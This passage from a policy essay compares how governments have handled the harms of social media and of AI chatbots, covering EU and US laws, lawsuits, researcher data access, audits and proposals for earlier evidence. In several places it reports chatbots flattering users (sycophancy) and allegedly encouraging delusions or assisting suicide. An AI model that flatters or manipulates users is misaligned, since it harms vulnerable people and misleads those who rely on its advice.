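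Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but a company is again deciding what the public may know. METR did see the evidence, whereas no outsider had seen Facebook's research in 2018. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

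Kapoor and colleagues answer that tests like METR's mostly use tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. They had AI agents do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Those results date from the summer, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

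METR's finding and the normal-technology view can both be true, because METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast society changes. The disagreement is over which effects of AI depend on slow organizations acting first. A hospital must approve an AI tool before it changes how doctors treat patients, but a lonely teenager can confide in a chatbot, or a man can ask one to settle a quarrel with his sister, without anyone's approval. OpenAI's sycophantic update also reached users without having to wait for a slow organization. So the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect people fairly well from sudden changes at work, but much less from the personal harms that make AI resemble social media.

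Slow organizations are also a mixed blessing for anyone who hopes to use the extra time, since parliaments and regulators are organizations too.

### What governments have done so far

Italy's privacy regulator used an existing data protection law to block ChatGPT four months after its launch, while new laws took longer. It lifted the block about a month later.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT |
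| February 2025 | The EU AI Act's first bans take effect, including one on harmful manipulation |
| August 2025 | The act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 and its companion-chatbot law take effect |
| June 2026 | The EU approves a delay to its rules on high-risk AI; Florida sues OpenAI |
| August 2026 | The EU requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
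| October 2026 | Eight more US states sue OpenAI |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The EU's high-risk rules are due to apply |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the EU published the final law in July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The law will take full effect only in 2028, seven years after the proposal, while the Digital Services Act went from proposal to full application in a little over three years. European lawmakers started earlier in the technology's life with AI than with social media, but they did not work faster.

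In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to changes that give companies more time to comply with its AI Act (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). Rules for "high-risk" systems in eight areas will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, but the duty to disclose AI kept its original date (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The postponed rules cover uses such as hiring and policing. They also cover AI intended to influence how people vote, so the delay affects the part of the act closest to political persuasion. The same package added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

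In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the act requires too much of high-risk systems and objects that the delay doesn't change those requirements. People who think the act is too weak could also object to the delay, because it leaves the requirements unenforced for longer.

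In the United States, individual states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These three laws mainly concern severe accidents and misuse. California's companion-chatbot law deals with harms closer to everyday life. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the companion is not human.

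State attorneys general have acted faster on AI than they did on social media. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children only in October 2023, 13 years after Instagram's launch. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. No court has ruled on the allegations.

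Congress held Blumenthal's hearing within six months of ChatGPT's release but has still passed no general law on AI. A narrower 2025 law requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. The bill has not become law. Reisman reads the November midterm elections as a mandate for stronger regulation, but the new Congress does not meet until January.

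### Years of delay and people exposed

A delay matters more when more people are using the product. One way to account for both the delay and the number of users is to count user-years, where one user-year is one person using a service for one year. If 100 million people use the service throughout a two-year delay, that is 200 million user-years.

The next table applies this to Facebook and ChatGPT, using Facebook's published monthly users and weekly figures for ChatGPT from DemandSage and OpenAI. It assumes steady growth between the known dates. DemandSage's 2023 figures are doubtful, but they are small enough to make little difference.

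| Service | From | To | Years | User-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 million users (August 2008) | EU rule on feeds (August 2023) | 15 | 25 billion |
| Facebook | Company evidence of angrier posts (autumn 2018) | EU rule on feeds (August 2023) | 4.9 | 13 billion |
| ChatGPT | 100 million users (January 2023) | EU ban on harmful manipulation (February 2025) | 2 | 0.3 billion |
| ChatGPT | 100 million users (January 2023) | California's companion law (January 2026) | 2.9 | 0.9 billion |
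| ChatGPT | 100 million users (January 2023) | EU disclosure rule (August 2026) | 3.5 | 1.5 billion |
| ChatGPT | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (October 2024) | California's companion law (January 2026) | 1.2 | 0.7 billion |

The lawsuit in the last row was against Character.AI, a companion service, so ChatGPT's users there stand in for chatbot users in general.

By all these measures, the first rules on chatbots came sooner and after less exposure. Even the slowest response to ChatGPT in the table took less time than the fastest response to Facebook, and it came after about a ninth as many user-years.

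The comparison looks different if both services are measured at the same age. In their first four years, Facebook accumulated about 50 million user-years and ChatGPT about 1.8 billion, more than thirty times as many. But the totals are similar if the count starts when each service reached 100 million users. Over the next 3.9 years, ChatGPT accumulated 1.8 billion user-years and Facebook about 2 billion. Counting from launch therefore supports the claim that AI has exposed people at an unprecedented rate, but counting from mass use does not.

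These estimates are rough. They count ChatGPT's users weekly but Facebook's monthly, which leaves out more of ChatGPT's occasional users. The table omits Gemini and other chatbots, as well as Instagram and YouTube. It counts users worldwide, although a European or Californian rule protects only some of them. A user-year can also represent either an hour of scrolling every day or one recipe request a week. Since more than half of Facebook's users returned daily and only about a quarter of American AI users do, counting days of use would make exposure to chatbots look smaller.

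However, any further delay would now affect a great many people. With 1.2 billion weekly users, ChatGPT adds 1.2 billion user-years every year, a rate Facebook did not reach until about 2014, ten years after its launch. The table also counts only up to the first rule on any subject, which may not address the harms that matter. None of the laws described here deals directly with sycophancy, and the EU's rules on AI meant to influence votes are still a year away.

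## Ways for institutions to respond sooner

A government that has not prepared for a harm must gather evidence, agree on a law and set up an enforcement body after the harm appears. Institutions can do some of this work in advance, so that they have evidence sooner, existing laws cover new products without another vote, and people are better prepared for harms the laws miss.

### Getting evidence sooner

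#### A right to platforms' data

Before the DSA, outside researchers depended on whatever internal data platforms chose to share, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide by Ireland's media regulator. Article 40 of the act gives researchers a legal right to data for studying the risks the act covers. They can ask a platform for public data, such as posts. If they pass a vetting process, they can also get internal data, such as records of which posts the ranking showed to whom.

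The vetting is demanding, as Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must show that they can't get the data any other way, have no commercial interest and can store the data securely. They must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, and for most platforms that country is Ireland.

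The procedure for internal data opened in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the act. Weller said that regulators had not approved any requests by mid-September 2026. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this procedure to study Google's AI summaries, but this may mean only that the group had applied. Even if regulators had approved its request, one approval in eleven months would be very few. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own request failed, to help others learn from it.

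Public data is easier to get, but approval rates vary by company. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to a tracker that relies on researchers' own accounts.

One cause of the delay is that one office handles so much of the work. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) reports that Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Another cause is that the act never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer only ready-made, anonymized totals. Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds before they can request it, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are still superficial. In 2016, an outside researcher with this right could have asked Facebook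 for data on how people came to join extremist groups, but only if they already suspected that the company had it.

Giving researchers access to platform data also puts users' privacy at risk. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's app. While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, but Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell such data.

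#### Audits

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks every year and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the resulting reports now cover new harms fairly quickly. In 2025, most companies treated AI as an emerging threat. A year later, Google listed the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots or turn to AI when they are thinking about suicide.

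The reports have had less effect on what companies do. Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. A company can also describe a risk in a way that suits it. X was under investigation over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, but in its report it described such images mainly as something people make elsewhere. Scott and Jahangir caution that none of these documents shows whether users are safe.

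Chatbots are harder to audit than social media feeds because their conversations are private. Belli thinks AI companies now test themselves and ask for trust, as social media companies did in the 2010s. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly let companies choose the tests and define harmful behaviour. Illinois will require outside audits, but only from 2028.

Belli takes European food law as a model. A food business is legally responsible for the safety of what it sells and must keep records of its procedures, but the law defines "safe", and public inspectors take samples. For chatbots, a regulator could write a set of test conversations, run them on the products people use and publish the results. Setting limits would be harder than for food, because toxicologists can say how much lead is dangerous, but nobody has established how often a chatbot can take the user's side before it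 does harm.

Outside researchers can already do some testing. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six of the seven kinds of harm in a proposed Canadian law. They tried to draw out harmful answers over several turns of conversation, in English and French. They tested the consumer websites separately from the versions sold to software developers, because the two can behave differently. This method needs nobody's permission, but it can't show how often real users have such conversations.

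#### Reports from the public

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner, died by suicide in 2017. An inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". Her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about what she had seen in her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, start from this case. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias runs a laboratory at Cornell that studies technology with the public's help. They want public registries where people can report harm from technology, much as drivers' crash reports inform car safety. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, describes a "bad if true" list based on such reports. Possible harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence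 came in, so researchers would know what to study first and companies could look for fixes early.

A registry can reveal a new kind of harm quickly, but it can't show how common the harm is or whether the product caused it. The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 108,000 deaths a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have discussed their feelings with it, and a list of honest reports from their families could start a panic. Reports are more informative if they include what the chatbot said, because investigators can then look for a fault that the company could fix.

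#### Testing a remedy before the proof is complete

Researchers usually have to show that a product causes harm before anyone will test a remedy. Orben and Matias think this order helps companies, which can withhold data and then point to the lack of evidence. They instead propose a system of "minimum viable evidence." According to the University of Cambridge, a panel of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence justifies testing a remedy, and would require less if the company obstructed outside research and kept its own safety tests secret.

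Suppose parents report that a companion chatbot's replies make teenagers feel guilty for saying goodnight, and that the teenagers are losing sleep. Before the reports, the panel thought there was a 10 percent chance that such replies harm sleep, or odds of 1 to 9. It considers reports like these three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance.

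The panel calls for a trial if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that the harm is real, or at least a 20 percent chance if the company doesn't open its records. The evidence in the records may be five times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, or the reverse.

| What the company does | Chance that the harm is real | Chance required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds its records | 25% | 20% | Trial |
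| Opens records that suggest harm | 62.5% | 50% | Trial |
| Opens records that suggest no harm | 6.25% | 50% | No trial |

If the panel always required 50 percent, a company with damaging records could avoid the trial by hiding them. The lower requirement removes that advantage and gives a company with reassuring records a good reason to publish them. The rule also partly addresses Meta's warning that companies will stop studying their own effects if people condemn them for it, because a company with no research to show could face the lower requirement too.

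In the trial, half of the teenagers would get a version of the chatbot that simply says goodnight. If they slept better than the others, researchers would have shown that the guilt-inducing replies did harm and that removing them helps. They wouldn't need to spend years establishing the harm before testing a remedy.

A 20 percent requirement would lead to more false alarms. If the panel's estimates are accurate, up to four in five trials could test a remedy for a harm that doesn't exist. That is acceptable when the remedy is a plain goodnight, which is a small change and easy to undo, but not when it is a ban on teenagers using the product. A panel might also raise its estimates because a harm is in the news. Mansfield and colleagues want better research first, but the two approaches are compatible, since a randomized trial avoids several flaws that make surveys unreliable.

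Orben and Matias's system is still a proposal, and a company that withholds data can also refuse to run a trial. Researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation. Phone apps are much harder to alter from outside, so a regulator would need the power to order a trial.

### Writing laws that reach new products sooner

#### Thresholds

Some laws apply automatically once a product reaches a measured size. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act are for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as services of this size, and they must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT will be just over four years old by then,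 while Facebook was 19 when it first had to meet the same duties.

Because of the threshold, the EU didn't have to pass a new law, but its response still took time. The Commission was already considering the step in October 2025, and by the time it acted, ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, three and a half times the threshold.

The DSA also fits ChatGPT badly. It has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it is unclear how far a search engine's duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the chat function doesn't count, the law could cover ChatGPT's choice of news sources but not the flattering advice it gives a man about his sister. The classification still requires outside audits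 and a public archive of advertisements, and gives researchers a right to data.

A size threshold largely answers the common objection that early regulation protects large companies from small competitors that can't afford lawyers, because a new company has none of the extra duties until it is big. The largest companies also pay an annual fee towards their own supervision. Some have gone to court to stay off the list. The online shops Amazon and Zalando both lost and have appealed, according to Peers. The drawback of a threshold is that size is a poor measure of danger, since a manipulative companion app with 40 million European users would escape the strictest duties.

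Thresholds based on how powerful a model is have other weaknesses. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, West of the AI Now Institute objects that OpenAI's call to regulate models above a certain level leaves out everything the company already sells. Such thresholds can also catch more small developers over time, as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

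A threshold based on harm would be better, if anyone could measure it. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, derive one mathematically. In their model, AI makes errors, people pass them on, and companies train the next AI partly on what people have written. In a simplified form, errors die out only if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − f)] < 1

Here μ (mu) is the share of people's information that comes from AI, α (alpha) is how strongly social networks amplify errors, and δ (delta) is the share of errors that people correct or forget in each round. A filter removes a share *f* of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. With μ at 0.3, α at 1.5 and δ at 0.2, the left side is 1.08 without a filter, so errors keep growing. To stop the growth, the filter has to remove more than a third of the AI's errors. But these values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.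 The main argument for using size is that regulators can count users today.

#### Duties on design

A law can list the content that platforms must remove, or it can make companies responsible for how they build their products. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the DSA takes the second approach with the largest platforms. While a list of banned content covers only what lawmakers thought of, a duty on design can cover a feature that didn't exist when the law passed, as the Commission showed with TikTok's paid-viewing scheme.

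Duties on design also threaten free speech less, though this depends on the duty. Turning off infinite scroll affects every opinion equally. But reducing "negative effects on civic discourse", another of the DSA's aims, requires someone to decide which posts have those effects, and a company may hide lawful posts for fear of a fine.

*New Evidence Shows Blaming Social Media for Political Polarization Is Misguided*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that rules for algorithms will be ineffective at best if lawmakers base them on a false belief that feeds polarize people. This is a strong objection to a rule whose only purpose is to reduce polarization. Meta's 2020 experiment suggests that requiring chronological feeds would not have reduced it. The objection is much weaker against limits on autoplay for children, which lawmakers justify by pointing to compulsive use and lost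 sleep.

Design rules for children create a privacy problem because companies must find out which users are children. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EU's data protection regulators tell platforms to avoid age checks that reveal exactly who a user is. They also say that the DSA's duty to protect children doesn't by itself justify storing a user's age permanently. Platforms therefore have to identify which users are children without learning who they are, so they can't use the simplest method, which is to copy everyone's passport.

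#### Liability

Courts can respond to a harm that no legislator foresaw if injured people are allowed to sue. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to stop companies from using Section 230 as a defense against claims about generative AI. David Evan Harris (2024), an adviser on AI policy, cited the bill in testimony to the Senate, but Congress never passed it.

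Lawsuits have already won changes to social media that Congress didn't. In August 2026 Meta agreed to limit teenagers' time on its platforms by default and restrict their use late at night, as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement that still needed a court's approval (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on access to platform data, asks who will be able to check whether the limits work. Unless others have a right to the data, Meta may again be the only one able to check.

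Liability comes after the injury, and this settlement came almost 16 years after Instagram's launch. Lawsuits also work only when a court can trace the harm to a specific victim, as with a teenager's death, so they can't address a country becoming slightly more hostile. Fear of lawsuits could make products worse too, for example if a chatbot refused to talk to anyone who mentioned suicide.

#### Review and expiry dates

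Lawmakers who act on thin evidence can require a later review of the law. Australia's law on social media accounts for under-16s requires an independent review within two years. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider the Act's list of banned practices every year. Lawmakers can go further by setting an expiry date, so that the law ends unless the legislature renews it.

A review has to cover the whole law, or parts of it will go out of date, as the penalties in the US Clean Air Act did. Expiry dates suit rules that might turn out to be mistakes, such as a ban adopted during a panic. But they encourage companies to delay and lobby until the law lapses, and a legislature too divided to pass a law may also fail to renew a good one.

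### Helping society adapt

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI models to become less effective as training gets cheaper, because more people will be able to build powerful models or strip the safeguards from existing ones. They therefore want governments to put more effort into adaptation, meaning changes elsewhere in society that reduce the damage from available AI. They trace how the use of AI leads to an initial harm and then to wider effects, and look for a way to intervene at each stage.

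Suppose someone clones a candidate's voice to tell voters the wrong date for an election. The framework suggests three kinds of response:

- *Avoid* the misuse by making it a crime, or by requiring social media accounts to prove that a human runs them.
- *Defend* against the deception with tools that verify where a recording came from, corrections attached to posts and public awareness campaigns.
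- *Remedy* the damage with an impartial investigation or, in an extreme case, a new election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes.

Each response has a drawback. Requiring people to prove they are human could end anonymity online, and a losing candidate could exploit the power to rerun elections. Bernardi and colleagues offer these responses as examples and don't assess how well they would work.

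The framework suits deliberate misuse better than sycophancy. When a chatbot flatters its user, there is no criminal to deter, and users struggle to defend themselves because the flattery makes them trust the chatbot more. The obvious fix is to change the chatbot. Bernardi and colleagues don't dispute this, since they present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI.

Adaptation can be described as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. Knowing about a risk isn't enough to complete the cycle. People widely understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments did much to reduce it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from AI, so that a government could find society's weak points before a crisis.

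Schools, public offices and courts all have a part in this, but there is little evidence yet about what works:

- Ireland's regulator supplies lessons on AI and media literacy for primary and secondary schools, listed in Coimisiún na Meán's *Information for educators*. Offering lessons is cheap, but it doesn't show that pupils become harder to mislead.
- Officials who use chatbots often get the advice to keep a "human in the loop". Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, found that such advice often doesn't explain what the human should do, so a tired official could approve an answer without checking it.
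- Coroners need the power to obtain data quickly. Since Molly Russell's inquest, Britain's Online Safety Act has allowed the communications regulator to demand it for them when a child has died.

### Which mistakes these tools would have prevented

Napoli and Adi (2025), in *On moving fast and breaking things.. again*, look for errors in social media governance that governments could repeat with AI. They discuss treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on companies to regulate themselves, and having no dedicated regulator. The table matches each tool to the error it addresses most directly.

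| Tool | Error | What it might have changed | Useful if the effect on polarization was small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to data | Self-regulation | Outsiders could have studied recommendations of extremist groups from 2016 | Yes |
| Independent audits | Self-regulation | An auditor could have reported in 2019 that parties were turning negative | Yes |
| Public registry | Self-regulation | Warnings from Myanmar would have been on record from 2012 | Yes |
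| Early trials of remedies | Innovation first | Researchers could have tested fixes to Facebook's 2018 ranking within months | Yes, if the remedy is cheap |
| Size thresholds | Innovation first | Facebook would have had extra duties by 2011 | Depends on the duties |
| Duties on design | Innovation first | Autoplay and infinite scroll might have come with limits | Only for other harms |
| Liability | Self-regulation | Courts could have forced out internal research sooner | Yes, for injuries to individuals |
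| Well-staffed regulator | No dedicated regulator | Someone outside the company could have acted on the evidence | Yes |

Half of the tools address self-regulation, and AI companies still rely heavily on it. Just Security (2026) argues that internal checks at Anthropic and OpenAI often fall short and notes that OpenAI's safety committee doesn't publish its decisions.

Myanmar is the hardest case for all of these tools. Facebook already had the warnings, so more evidence would have helped only if someone could have made the company act. A national regulator would have belonged to the state that was persecuting the Rohingya, and a European regulator's job is to protect Europeans. Appel's *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI regulation can learn from social media, recommends a more global perspective. But of these tools, only lawsuits in a company's home country offer people in places like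 Myanmar much chance of a remedy, and Section 230 has made those lawsuits difficult.

Tools that produce evidence, such as a right to data, are useful whether or not feeds increase polarization. If feeds had a large effect, a right to data in 2012 could have revealed it before the platforms became so hard to change. If they had almost none, the same data could have spared legislators years of argument about echo chambers and let them concentrate on children's safety and incitement to violence. Rules on which political posts platforms must promote are riskier, because they help only if feeds have a substantial effect but harm free speech either way.
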